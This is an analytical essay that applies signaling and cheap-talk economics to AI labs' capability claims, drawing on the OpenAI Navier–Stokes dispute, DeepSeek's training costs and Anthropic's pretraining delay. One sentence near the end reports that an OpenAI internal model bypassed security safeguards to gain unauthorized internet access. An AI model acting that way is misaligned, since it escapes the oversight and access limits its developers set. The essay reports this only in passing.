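If B has no breakthrough, news that A has one cuts B's effort by about 30 percent, because a breakthrough would now only bring B level with A instead of putting it ahead. If B already has a breakthrough, the same news raises its effort by about 75 percent, because B had thought it was comfortably ahead and now learns that either firm could win with its next success.

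A firm that cannot see its rival's progress takes a risk by revealing a breakthrough. Kocourek found that firms reveal at once only when research is hard, because the rival is then likely to take a long time to make its own breakthrough. When research is easy, they never reveal, because they expect the rival to catch up soon. When the difficulty is intermediate, each firm prefers to wait for the other to reveal first. A firm that reveals its breakthrough also ends up knowing less than its rival, because the rival will then keep any breakthrough of its own secret.

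Ding describes two later papers on disclosing progress in a race. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that one firm has a wider lead, and firms in their model disclose when the discouraging effect outweighs the encouraging one. According to Ding, a lead makes faster investment more valuable to a rival that can still contest it and less valuable to a rival that cannot overcome it.

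Most of this research assumes that the firm can prove what it says. Kocourek describes disclosure in the model as "always verifiable, not cheap talk", and gives the example of SpaceX's launches, which show what a rocket can do without revealing the technology. In Gill's (2008) *Strategic disclosure of intermediate research results*, the leading firm discloses its actual results, even though they may help its rival, to show its commitment to the project and perhaps persuade the rival to leave.

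If claims didn't require proof, a lab that had made no breakthrough would claim one too, unless B's response would hurt it. Suppose B's departure is worth 5 to any lab that remains, but a weak lab would also lose 7 because it relies on copying B's published methods. Then only a strong lab would tell B that B has no chance of catching up.

News of a breakthrough may also change what a rival thinks of its own prospects. In Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), neither firm knows at the start whether the first stage of a project is possible. Suppose B gives a problem an even chance of being solvable and, if it is, expects to solve it at an average rate of once a year. After two years of failure, B would put the chance at 12 percent from its own experience alone. Proof that A had succeeded would raise it to 100 percent, so B would learn both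 that it was behind and that the problem could be solved.

### The Navier–Stokes rumor

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 began with a rumor of this kind. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked privately on the equations of fluid flow for about a year. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they used several AI models, including Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By August 22 they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They then began turning the AI-written argument into readable papers.

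On September 1, OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28, and says the model's test results encouraged it to try the problems too. It assigned all the open Millennium problems and a few others to agents, which are copies of the model that work on their own and exchange messages. It asked some groups of agents to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth, and others to prove that they can blow up.

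Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem that has no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents found a proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that OpenAI told reporters a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

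The rumor was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Millennium problem, although they said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI could still infer from it that such problems might now be within reach of AI. OpenAI apparently did not learn which problems had supposedly been solved, since it tried all of them, or what the answer to the Navier–Stokes question was supposed to be, since it tried both possibilities. It says it only later connected the rumor with Buckmaster and Alpöge.

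Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI learned more than this. On September 3, he heard through Alpöge that OpenAI knew of their progress and had adopted the same method, which relies on a smooth outside force. He called this "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else working on that approach. If OpenAI did learn the method from them, it received much more precise information than the rumor it describes.

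OpenAI did not need much confidence in the rumor to act on it. If an attempt costs $5 million and a solution is worth $100 million in reputation, a 5 percent chance of success justifies trying. OpenAI also had less reason than usual to suspect exaggeration. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to keep working on their papers and published early because word had leaked, so they had little to gain from spreading the story.

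Kocourek's model may explain why a report of complete success provoked a rival instead of discouraging it. The race in the model ends when one firm wins, but OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize money and describes its aim as reporting on its models' progress. If the contest was over whose models could do such mathematics, OpenAI was like a firm that already had a breakthrough of its own, and in the model, such a firm speeds up. This is only one reading of a single case, and OpenAI might have tested its new model on hard problems anyway.

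### What the checked proof leaves open

On September 6, OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge, believing the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered to release the results together. The talks went badly. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster announced the Euler results just before midnight on September 7, and OpenAI announced its proof the next morning. OpenAI accepts that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force and claims credit for solving Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine notes that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

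The Lean check cannot settle this dispute because it does not show where the ideas came from. It confirms the mathematics, once someone has made sure that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It also says that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

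The similarity of the two approaches is also in dispute. Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The same article reported that OpenAI's solution to the full problem used a method similar to the pair's. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", which Buckmaster disputes.

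A rival trying to judge OpenAI's progress can tell from the proof that OpenAI had a correct solution by September 8, but has to take OpenAI's word for the number of agents, the 88 hours and the cost. It also has to judge how much the staff contributed. By OpenAI's account, they gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The finished proof looks the same with or without such help, but a model that can find it unaided in four days is a greater threat than one that needed a hint about the method.

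The episode may also make such news scarcer. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that even a rumor can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the original researchers have finished. He warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. He was also one of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, who signed a declaration that competition among AI companies could damage the field. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models a similar effect among firms, in which very large rewards for winning a race can lead them to hide intermediate discoveries that would have helped others.

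### The "AGI era"

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI said that GPT‑6 Astra marked the beginning of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes AGI as a hypothetical situation in which AI can learn and reason like humans. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model".

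A vague claim can inform a rival if both sides know roughly where its boundaries lie. "Advanced" was useful in the three-claim equilibrium because B knew that only labs above 0.467 would say it. "AGI" has no agreed boundary, so one lab might use it for any progress above 0.4 and another only for progress above 0.9. If B knew which definition A was using, B could still learn something from the claim. But A can choose a definition after seeing what its model can do, and a weak lab can choose an easier one than a strong lab would.

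The claim also seems hard to disprove. An error in the Navier–Stokes proof would have embarrassed OpenAI, and its rivals had every reason to look for one. But according to Live Science, scientists are not sure anyone can tell whether AI has reached AGI, and independent researchers attribute GPT‑6 Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization rather than general intelligence. A rival would learn more from testing the released model on its own tasks than from OpenAI's name for the era.

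## Costly signals: which acts set a strong lab apart from a weak one

A weak lab can call its newest model the start of an era as easily as a strong lab can. To convince rivals, a strong lab has to do something that a weak lab would not find worth copying. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when such an act succeeds, using education as the example.

### The separating condition

Spence divides what an employer can observe into *indices*, such as age, which applicants cannot change, and *signals*, such as education, which they can acquire at a cost. For an AI lab, past releases are an index and anything it chooses to do next is a potential signal. Applicants choose the amount of education that maximizes their wage minus the cost of that education, and employers set wages based on what they have learned about earlier workers with the same education. Spence's critical assumption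 is that education, which need not teach anything useful, costs able workers less than others, counting time and effort as well as money.

Suppose that Lab A guarantees the first 100 jobs its new model does for customers, paying them 1 unit for each job the model gets wrong. A strong lab's model fails on 4 jobs in 100 and a weak lab's on 13, so the guarantee would cost a strong lab 4 units and a weak lab 13. Being believed strong is worth 10 units to either type of lab, perhaps because Lab B would then leave the market. Lab B sees the offer and has to act before anyone knows how the jobs turn out.

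If B takes the guarantee as a sign of strength, a strong lab that offers it gains 10 and pays 4, for a profit of 6. A weak lab would gain 10 and pay 13, for a loss of 3. So only a strong lab makes the offer, and B reads it correctly. In general, an act separates the two types if

cost to the strong lab < gain from being believed strong < cost to the weak lab

Both halves of the condition are necessary. If the guarantee cost a strong lab 12, neither type would offer it. If it cost a weak lab 9, both types would offer it and B would learn nothing, even though the weak lab would be paying more than twice as much as the strong one.

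The signal persuades B because it would have cost a weak lab 13 units. The 4 units it costs a strong lab add nothing to B's confidence, so a signal can work even when it costs an honest sender little.

### How large a signal B needs to see

A can also choose how many jobs to cover. Each extra job adds 0.04 units to a strong lab's expected payout and 0.13 to a weak lab's. This illustrates the *single-crossing condition*, the assumption that a little more of the signal always costs a stronger sender less, relative to its benefit, than it costs a weaker one. The name comes from a graph on which economists draw a curve for each type of lab, through the combinations of guarantee and reputation that leave that lab equally well off. The weak lab's curve is steeper because it needs a bigger gain in reputation to cover one more job, so the strong lab's curve can cross it only once.

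A weak lab will not copy a guarantee that covers 77 jobs or more, because it would pay out more than 10 units. A strong lab will cover up to 250 jobs before its payout reaches 10. B could treat any number from 77 to 250 as the mark of a strong lab, and the two types would separate. Spence likewise found infinitely many equilibria in his example that differ only in how much education employers expect. B learns the same thing about the lab whichever number it expects, but a strong lab pays about 3 units if B expects 77 jobs and all 10 if B expects 250.

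Single crossing does not guarantee that a suitable signal exists. Spence gives an example in which education comes only in large blocks. Similarly, suppose that A can cover only 50 jobs or 300. Covering 50 would cost a weak lab 6.5 units, so it would copy the offer. Covering 300 would cost a strong lab 12 units, more than its reputation is worth, so the strong lab cannot use either offer to show that its model is better.

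### Pooling and the intuitive criterion

Labs may also settle into a pattern where B learns nothing from the signal. Suppose one lab in four is strong, and the value of B's opinion to A rises from 0 to 10 units in proportion to how likely B thinks it is that A is strong. If no lab offers a guarantee, B still puts that probability at one in four, and every lab gets 2.5 units. This is a pooling equilibrium as long as B would not think better of a lab that unexpectedly offered a guarantee.

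In another pooling equilibrium, every lab guarantees ten jobs because B would assume a lab without a guarantee is weak. The guarantee costs a strong lab 0.4 units and a weak lab 1.3, and both would lose 2.5 by withdrawing it. Spence pointed out that employers can go on demanding such qualifications indefinitely, even though they learn nothing from them.

These equilibria depend on what B would infer from an unexpected act. In 1987 the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for such beliefs, the *intuitive criterion*. Under this test, the receiver rules out any type that could not gain from the act even if the receiver drew the most favorable conclusion from it. Suppose that no lab offers guarantees, and A then offers to cover 100 jobs. Even if the offer fully convinced B that A was strong, a weak lab would end up with −3, which is less than the 2.5 it had without the offer.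 A strong lab could end up with 6, so B should conclude that A is strong. A strong lab would therefore gain by making the offer, so pooling is no longer an equilibrium.

When A can cover any number of jobs, this argument removes every pooling equilibrium in the example and all but the least costly separating equilibrium, in which a strong lab covers 77 jobs. For example, if B expects a strong lab to cover 100 jobs, a strong A could cover 80 instead. Copying that would cost a weak lab 10.4 units, so B should still be convinced.

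The criterion rules out less when the available signals are poor. If A can cover only 50 jobs or 300, a weak lab could get 3.5 units from covering 50 if B believed it was strong. Since both types might gain from the offer, B has no reason to think it came from a strong lab, and the criterion does not rule out the equilibrium without guarantees.

The criterion also gives a strange answer when almost all labs are strong. If 95 labs in 100 are strong and none offers a guarantee, each gets 9.5 units. Yet the criterion selects the equilibrium in which every strong lab gives up about 3 units to distinguish itself from the few weak ones and ends up with about 7. It seems doubtful that labs would behave this way.

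### Why signaling can waste resources

In Spence's model, the less able workers always lose from signaling, because employers would otherwise pay them the average wage. The able workers may lose too. Spence showed that they can gain only if the less able make up a large enough share of the population, and that the minimum share depends on the ratio of the two groups' costs. In the guarantee example, strong labs can gain only if weak labs make up more than 4/13 of the total (about 31 percent). If there are fewer weak labs, every lab would be better off if none offered guarantees. But no lab can stop offering one on its own, because B would take it to be weak.

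When employers demand more education than they need to tell workers apart, Spence wrote, the increases "improve the quality of the sorting not one bit". They only use up more of the able workers' time and money. The payouts under A's guarantee at least go to customers, but a demonstration that occupies fifty engineers for a month uses up work they could have put into the next model. But B makes better decisions when it knows who is strong, so whether the signal is wasteful overall depends on how else B could have learned the same thing. An outside test of both labs' models might give B that information with less money and work.

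### Burned money

The guarantee works because a weak lab would pay more for it than a strong one. An act that costs every lab the same can also separate them, if strong labs gain more from being believed strong. Suppose A spends 8 units on an advertising campaign that reveals nothing about its model. If being believed strong were worth 10 units to any lab, strong and weak labs would both run the campaign. But a weak lab may gain less, because customers will discover its weakness within weeks. If belief is worth 10 units to a strong lab and only 6 to a weak one, the campaign would earn the strong lab 2 units and lose the weak lab 2. Only the strong lab would then run it, and any other expense between 6 and 10 units would separate them in the same way.

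Economists call such spending *burned money*. The lab loses it whatever happens next, whereas a guarantee costs the lab something only if the model fails. Scholars of international relations call the first kind of signal "sinking costs" and the second "tying hands".

Austen-Smith and Banks (2000), in *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, added this kind of spending to Crawford and Sobel's model. A lab that is further along wants B to plan around a higher figure, so it gains more than a weaker lab would from raising B's estimate. Every lab can therefore reveal its exact progress by how much it burns. In the version of the model where all levels of progress are equally likely, a lab at level t with bias b burns 2bt. With a bias of 0.05, a lab at 0.50 burns 0.05, measured on the same scale as its payoff. To pass for a lab at 0.51, it would have to burn another 0.001, slightly more than the 0.0009 it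 would gain from the exaggeration.

When A burns money to reveal its progress precisely, its average loss, including the money burned, is about 0.053, compared with 0.018 when it makes one of three vague claims and burns nothing. B's expected squared error falls from 0.016 to zero, so A's loss rises by about twice as much as B's error falls. A lab that did not yet know its own progress would therefore prefer to rely on talk alone.

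In *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks' main theorem but confirmed that burning money can reveal a lab's exact capability. Kartik also showed that free claims and burned money can be combined, with weaker labs making free claims and the strongest burning money. In the example, labs above 0.467 would burn money instead of all making the same claim, "advanced". With free talk alone, B's response to the lab at 0.95 was 0.733. By burning money, that lab could get B to plan around 0.95, but it would have to burn so much that its total loss would rise from 0.071 to 0.095.

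Two more of Kartik's results suggest that rivals should give small stunts, such as a modest launch party, little more weight than the speeches that come with them. Except in borderline cases, the option to burn money cannot make uninformative cheap talk informative. And if A has only a little money to burn, the equilibria are close to those of cheap talk alone.

### What a weak lab could copy

B can test whether an act sets a strong lab apart by asking whether it would burden a weaker lab more or benefit it less. The answer varies a good deal across AI labs' actions.

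| Act | Would a weak lab pay more? | Would a weak lab gain less? | What B can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening access to a model | Not much | Yes, because users soon find its faults | How good the released model is |
| Releasing a model's weights | No, it probably gives up less | Yes, for the same reason | How good the model is and what it costs to run |
| Cutting prices | Yes, if its model is more expensive to run | Perhaps | Low running costs, or rich backers |
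| Buying a lot of computing power | No | Somewhat, because it makes worse use of the chips | Access to capital |
| Publishing a checkable result | Yes, if it can produce the result at all | Not necessarily | That the result is correct |

Opening access to a model sets a strong lab apart mainly because users of a weak model will complain within days. Serving a million users costs a weak lab about as much as a strong one. By the time users complain, observers no longer need the signal, because they can try the model on tasks of their own choosing. A lack of access is not good evidence of weakness, though, since a lab may withhold a model that it considers dangerous.

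Releasing the weights goes further than offering access only through a website, where the lab could quietly alter the model or withdraw it. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behavior. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, and the lab can't alter or withdraw those copies. But the decision to release them is a poor sign that a lab is ahead, because the lab with the best model gives up the most sales by letting others run it for free, while a lab in fifth place may have few customers to lose. B should judge such a lab by the model's test results and draw no conclusion from the decision to release the weights.

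Price cuts can reveal efficiency. Suppose that processing a million tokens costs an efficient lab $1 and an inefficient one $4, and that both charge $1.50. On a trillion tokens, the efficient lab makes $500,000 and the inefficient lab loses $2.5 million. A startup might not be willing to match the price for long at that loss, but a company with billions in the bank might accept it as a small advertising expense. The longer the price lasts and the more customers it attracts, the less likely it is to be a bluff. Even then, the low price may only show that the lab's model is small.

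Computing power is the weakest signal of the five. A chip costs a strong lab and a weak lab the same. A strong lab may gain more from the chip because it can train a better model with it, and in principle that difference could separate strong labs from weak ones, as burned money can. But Spence warned that if education raises productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone will get a lot of education and it may stop working as a signal. Chips are useful to any lab that can afford them, and a lab that has bought too many can rent them out.

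A large chip order shows mostly that a lab can raise money. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A rival that knew this would learn little about Anthropic's models from seeing the company order more chips. The investors' willingness to pay could be informative if they had tested unreleased models, but much less so if they were relying on the same announcements as everyone else.

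When others can check a result, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a lab can't pass off a false solution as correct. But a weak lab might pay human experts to produce a correct solution and credit its model. The strongest labs may also be reluctant to publish because they could reveal a valuable method.

### DeepSeek's weights and its training bill

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, along with its weights. Anyone, including rivals, could test the model's abilities, but DeepSeek also made a claim that nobody outside the company could test. R1 became the most popular model of its kind on Hugging Face, with 10.9 million downloads by the time Scientific American published *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

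Outsiders did have to take DeepSeek's word for the cost. The month before it released R1, DeepSeek had released V3, the base model for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

That figure covered only the final training of V3. The report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It was also based on the price of renting chips, which differs from what a company spends to buy them and build a data center. If the earlier experiments had used nine times as much computing power as the final run, the project would have cost about $56 million at the same rent, and the report would still have been accurate. People nevertheless compared the figure with much broader ones. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*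 reports that Sam Altman said in 2023 that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, without giving details.

Investors sold technology shares around the world because they feared that cheaper models would threaten the industry's leaders, according to The Sun Malaysia's *DeepSeek spent only US$294,000 on R1 training* (2025). Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on January 27, cutting its value by almost $600 billion. It is hard to tell how much the cost claim contributed, because investors were also reacting to a good model that anyone could download.

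Rival labs disagreed about what the news meant. Altman praised R1 and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases, a clear case of pursuit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3's cost was roughly in line with the industry's steadily falling costs. CTV News reported that other American companies and officials questioned DeepSeek's statements about its costs and technology.

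There was some reason to doubt DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 for $5.6 million. A lab that had spent ten times as much could have published the same figure for free, leaving aside any legal penalties for false claims. But the model's weights limited how far DeepSeek could have understated the cost. They show that V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters (the individual numbers among its weights) to process each token, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. To finish in the stated time, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its top rated speed for the usual 16-bit arithmetic, which is realistic. The claim was therefore plausible, but this check depends on the token count, which only DeepSeek could confirm.

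DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning the base model into R1 had cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. This figure, too, depends on what it includes. TechSpot describes a run of 80 hours on 512 chips, which would come to only about $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Most of the remainder went into R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor.

In the paper, DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned Nvidia A100 chips, which it had used for early experiments with smaller models. A dispute over more powerful chips remained unresolved. American officials had told Reuters in June that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the United States restricted their export, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

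DeepSeek also responded to the accusation that it had *distilled* OpenAI's models, meaning that it had trained its own model on their output. *Nvidia and OpenAI make a deal*, a news digest from the same month, reported that DeepSeek said such material had ended up in its training data inadvertently. If V3 did learn from OpenAI's output, OpenAI had in effect paid for part of V3's training, and a lab without a stronger model to learn from could not expect to match V3's training cost. Outsiders now had a detailed account of two training runs, but they still did not know the total DeepSeek had spent to make them possible.

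### Anthropic's delay as a signal of restraint

A lab may also want to show that it is willing to give up speed for safety, perhaps to persuade its rivals to slow down too, or to win over regulators and recruits. Here, outsiders cannot see how much the lab cares about safety, so the types are "careful" and "careless" instead of "strong" and "weak".

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. A careless lab could have published the same essay. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches human intentions). Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then, according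 to ABC News. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

To infer anything from the six-week delay, a rival needs to know how much ground the lab really lost. Suppose any lab that delays loses ground worth 8 units and gains a reputation for restraint worth 6. A careless lab would end up 2 units worse off. A careful lab that also valued the reduced danger at 5 would end up 3 better off, so only a careful lab would delay. But if the lost ground were worth only 3 units, a careless lab would gain 3 by delaying, and the delay wouldn't show whether a lab was careful.

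Amodei considers the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a much smaller effect. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, estimates from its model that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so a run that starts in January can presumably use better methods than one that started in November.

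A less conspicuous promise matters more by the same measure. Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the automation of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

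These estimates do not directly measure what Anthropic gives up. A product that arrives six weeks late could lose customers even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Investors did not seem worried about that, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved its price. But if investors do reward delays, a careless lab would also gain by announcing one.

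Rivals also cannot see whether Anthropic has paused anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause would have barely delayed it. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Better evidence could come from the outside evaluators that Anthropic had planned to host, and Amodei wrote that it had begun working with some. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not, so its record does not settle whether it is a strong lab or a weak one.

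The reason for a delay matters too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorized internet access. Even a fairly careless lab might stop after such an incident. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision. If that is true, Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's.

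A rival will find it harder to judge Anthropic's strength from the delay than its caution. A lab may wait because it is far enough ahead to do so or because its next model is not ready. ABC News noted that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently looked at Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was covering up a failure. It also gives a rival reason to be careful about treating the delay as six weeks to catch up, since by Lifland's estimate the rival may have gained only a few days.

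## Costs of lying: why claims are inflated and still informative

If DeepSeek had published a false training cost, it might have had to forge records, keep its engineers quiet and answer to a court. Such consequences place most real claims between cheap talk, where lying has none, and verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, names three sources of lying costs: penalties if someone checks, the effort of faking evidence, and a dislike of lying. This dislike may help explain why people in experiments often reveal more than the cheap-talk model predicts.

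### A price on the size of the lie

Kartik takes Crawford and Sobel's model and charges the sender for the distance between its claim and the truth. In the simplest version, a lab at t that claims to be at r pays k times the square of the gap:

A's payoff = −(a − t − b)² − k(r − t)²

The number k is the intensity of the lying cost. When k is zero, the claim is cheap talk. The cost depends on the square of the gap, so a tiny lie has almost no cost, while a slightly higher rating always benefits a lab with a positive bias. If B believed every claim, every such lab would therefore exaggerate at least a little.

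With free talk, B could not correct for exaggeration, because A could add back whatever B subtracted. A lying cost limits how much A adds. Suppose b = 0.05 and k = 0.5. If B believed every claim, A would overstate its progress by 0.033. If B subtracted 0.033, A would overstate it by 0.056, and if B subtracted 0.056, by 0.070. The increases keep shrinking, and the overstatement settles at 0.1, where B subtracts exactly what A adds.

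The full solution allows the overstatement to vary with progress. Let r(t) be the claim that a lab at t makes in equilibrium. If that lab made the claim of a lab at s instead, B would plan around s, and A's payoff would be

−(s − t − b)² − k(r(s) − t)²

In equilibrium, the lab must do best by choosing s = t. Setting the derivative with respect to s equal to zero at that point gives 2b − 2k(r(t) − t)r′(t) = 0, or

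r′(t) = b / (k(r(t) − t)), with r(0) = 0

Under the starting condition, the weakest lab tells the truth. B will recognize it as the weakest anyway, so lying would harm the lab and bring it no benefit.

When progress is just above zero, the overstatement is small, so r′(t) is large and claims rise much faster than progress. As progress increases, the overstatement grows toward b/k and r′(t) falls toward 1, so claims rise at nearly the same rate as progress. With k at 0.5, the overstatement's limit is 0.1, and labs with progress of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50 claim about 0.07, 0.18 and 0.60. With k at 2, the limit is 0.025, and the lab with progress of 0.50 claims 0.525.

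This is *language inflation*, routine overstatement that listeners expect and discount. B hears 0.60, works out that only a lab at 0.50 would say so, and plans around 0.50. The exaggeration doesn't mislead B, but the lab can't stop, because B would take a claim of 0.50 to come from a lab at 0.40. The lab wants B to plan around 0.55, so claiming 0.50 would give it a loss of 0.15², or 0.0225. Claiming 0.60 gives it a loss of 0.0075, two-thirds of which is the cost of lying.

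### Why the strongest labs still sound alike

The strongest labs cannot inflate their claims enough to set themselves apart, because the scale ends at 1. When k is 0.5, a lab at 0.90 would already have to claim 1.00 to distinguish itself from weaker labs, which leaves no higher claim for a lab at 0.95. Kartik proved that full separation is therefore impossible in this model, however large k is. He studied equilibria in which weaker labs' inflated claims reveal their exact progress, while the strongest labs all claim 1.00.

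All labs above 0.88 claim 1.00, and B plans around 0.94, the middle of that pool. A lab at 0.88 can join them or claim 0.98, which has B plan around 0.88. Claiming 1.00 is a larger lie and costs more, but it brings B's plan closer to the 0.93 the lab wants, so the two options are equally good for the lab.

| With b = 0.05 | Free talk, three claims | k = 0.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that share the top claim | Above 0.467 | Above 0.88 | Above 0.96 |
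| B's expected squared error | 0.016 | 0.00015 | 0.000004 |
| A's average loss, including lying costs | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Both sides do better when the cost of lying is higher. A lab that overstates its progress by b/k incurs a total cost of k(b/k)², or b²/k, so raising k lowers that total. A lab that did not yet know its own progress would therefore prefer to face a stricter law against exaggeration.

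As k becomes very large, claims approach the truth and the pool of labs at the top shrinks toward zero. The pool grows as k approaches zero. In the example, when k is below about 0.002, every lab can claim to be at the very top, so B can learn only from differences in wording that carry no extra cost, such as "leading" rather than "among the leaders". These differences sort the labs into the same three intervals as cheap talk did.

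Lying costs can also make claims informative at biases of 0.25 or more, where free talk conveys nothing. In Kartik's model, a lab's claims are informative whenever b is less than k + 0.25. A lab with a bias of 1 wants the highest possible rating whatever its progress, but B can still learn from its claims if k is above 0.75.

But B needs to know k to decode a claim. A claim of 0.60 comes from a lab at 0.50 if k is 0.5, and from a lab at about 0.575 if k is 2. Labs that face different laws, or whose staff differ in their willingness to lie, can make the same claim at different levels of progress.

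### Vague claims

A lab may try to avoid the cost of lying by being vague. Kartik extended the model to allow this, treating a vague statement as a lie only to the extent that its most charitable interpretation is false. A lab at 0.50 that says it is "somewhere above 0.4" has told the truth, so it incurs no such cost.

B can protect itself by treating "somewhere above 0.4" as a claim of exactly 0.4, the lowest figure it allows. After the usual discount, B plans around 0.30. The lab would have done better to say 0.50, which is also true and would have led B to plan around 0.40. If B treats silence and vagueness this way, no lab uses them. Like the unraveling of verifiable disclosures, this result requires a suspicious listener. If B instead responded with the midpoint of the range, 0.70, labs could be overrated without lying.

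### When the rival faces a yes-or-no decision

Exaggeration takes another form when B only has to decide whether to stay in the field. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models a sender whose penalty grows with the size of the lie and a receiver who chooses between two actions. To apply the model, suppose that B should leave if A's progress is at least 0.6, that B's departure is worth 0.02 to A, and that k is 0.5. A will then exaggerate its progress by at most 0.2.

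In the least informative equilibrium, labs between 0.5 and 0.7 all claim 0.7, and everyone else tells the truth. B leaves when it hears 0.7 or more, because even the labs claiming 0.7 are at 0.6 on average. A lab at 0.65 must exaggerate to convince B, correctly, that it should leave, while a lab at 0.9 can do so by telling the truth. A rival facing a choice like this should be most suspicious of claims that are only just high enough to make it leave.

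Sanesi and Vaccari also ask whether a second source with the opposite bias would help. Suppose a chip supplier knows A's progress and wants B to stay and keep buying. In the equilibria their test selects, B makes better decisions with the supplier's report if the supplier's own cost of lying is high enough. If that cost is low, the supplier may add as much distortion as it removes.

### Listeners who believe everything

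Credulous listeners can also turn cheap talk into costly talk. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a sender who faces no direct penalty for lying and speaks to a crowd, some of whom take every claim literally. The sender cares about the crowd's average response, as a company might care about its share price.

Suppose a quarter of Lab A's audience is credulous and b is 0.05. If A's true level is 0.50, it claims 0.70. The credulous quarter believes this and the rest correctly infer 0.50, so the average belief is 0.55, which is exactly what A wants. A higher claim would push the average too high. In general, A inflates its claim by b divided by the credulous share. It exaggerates more when fewer people believe it, because each of them has to be misled further to move the average.

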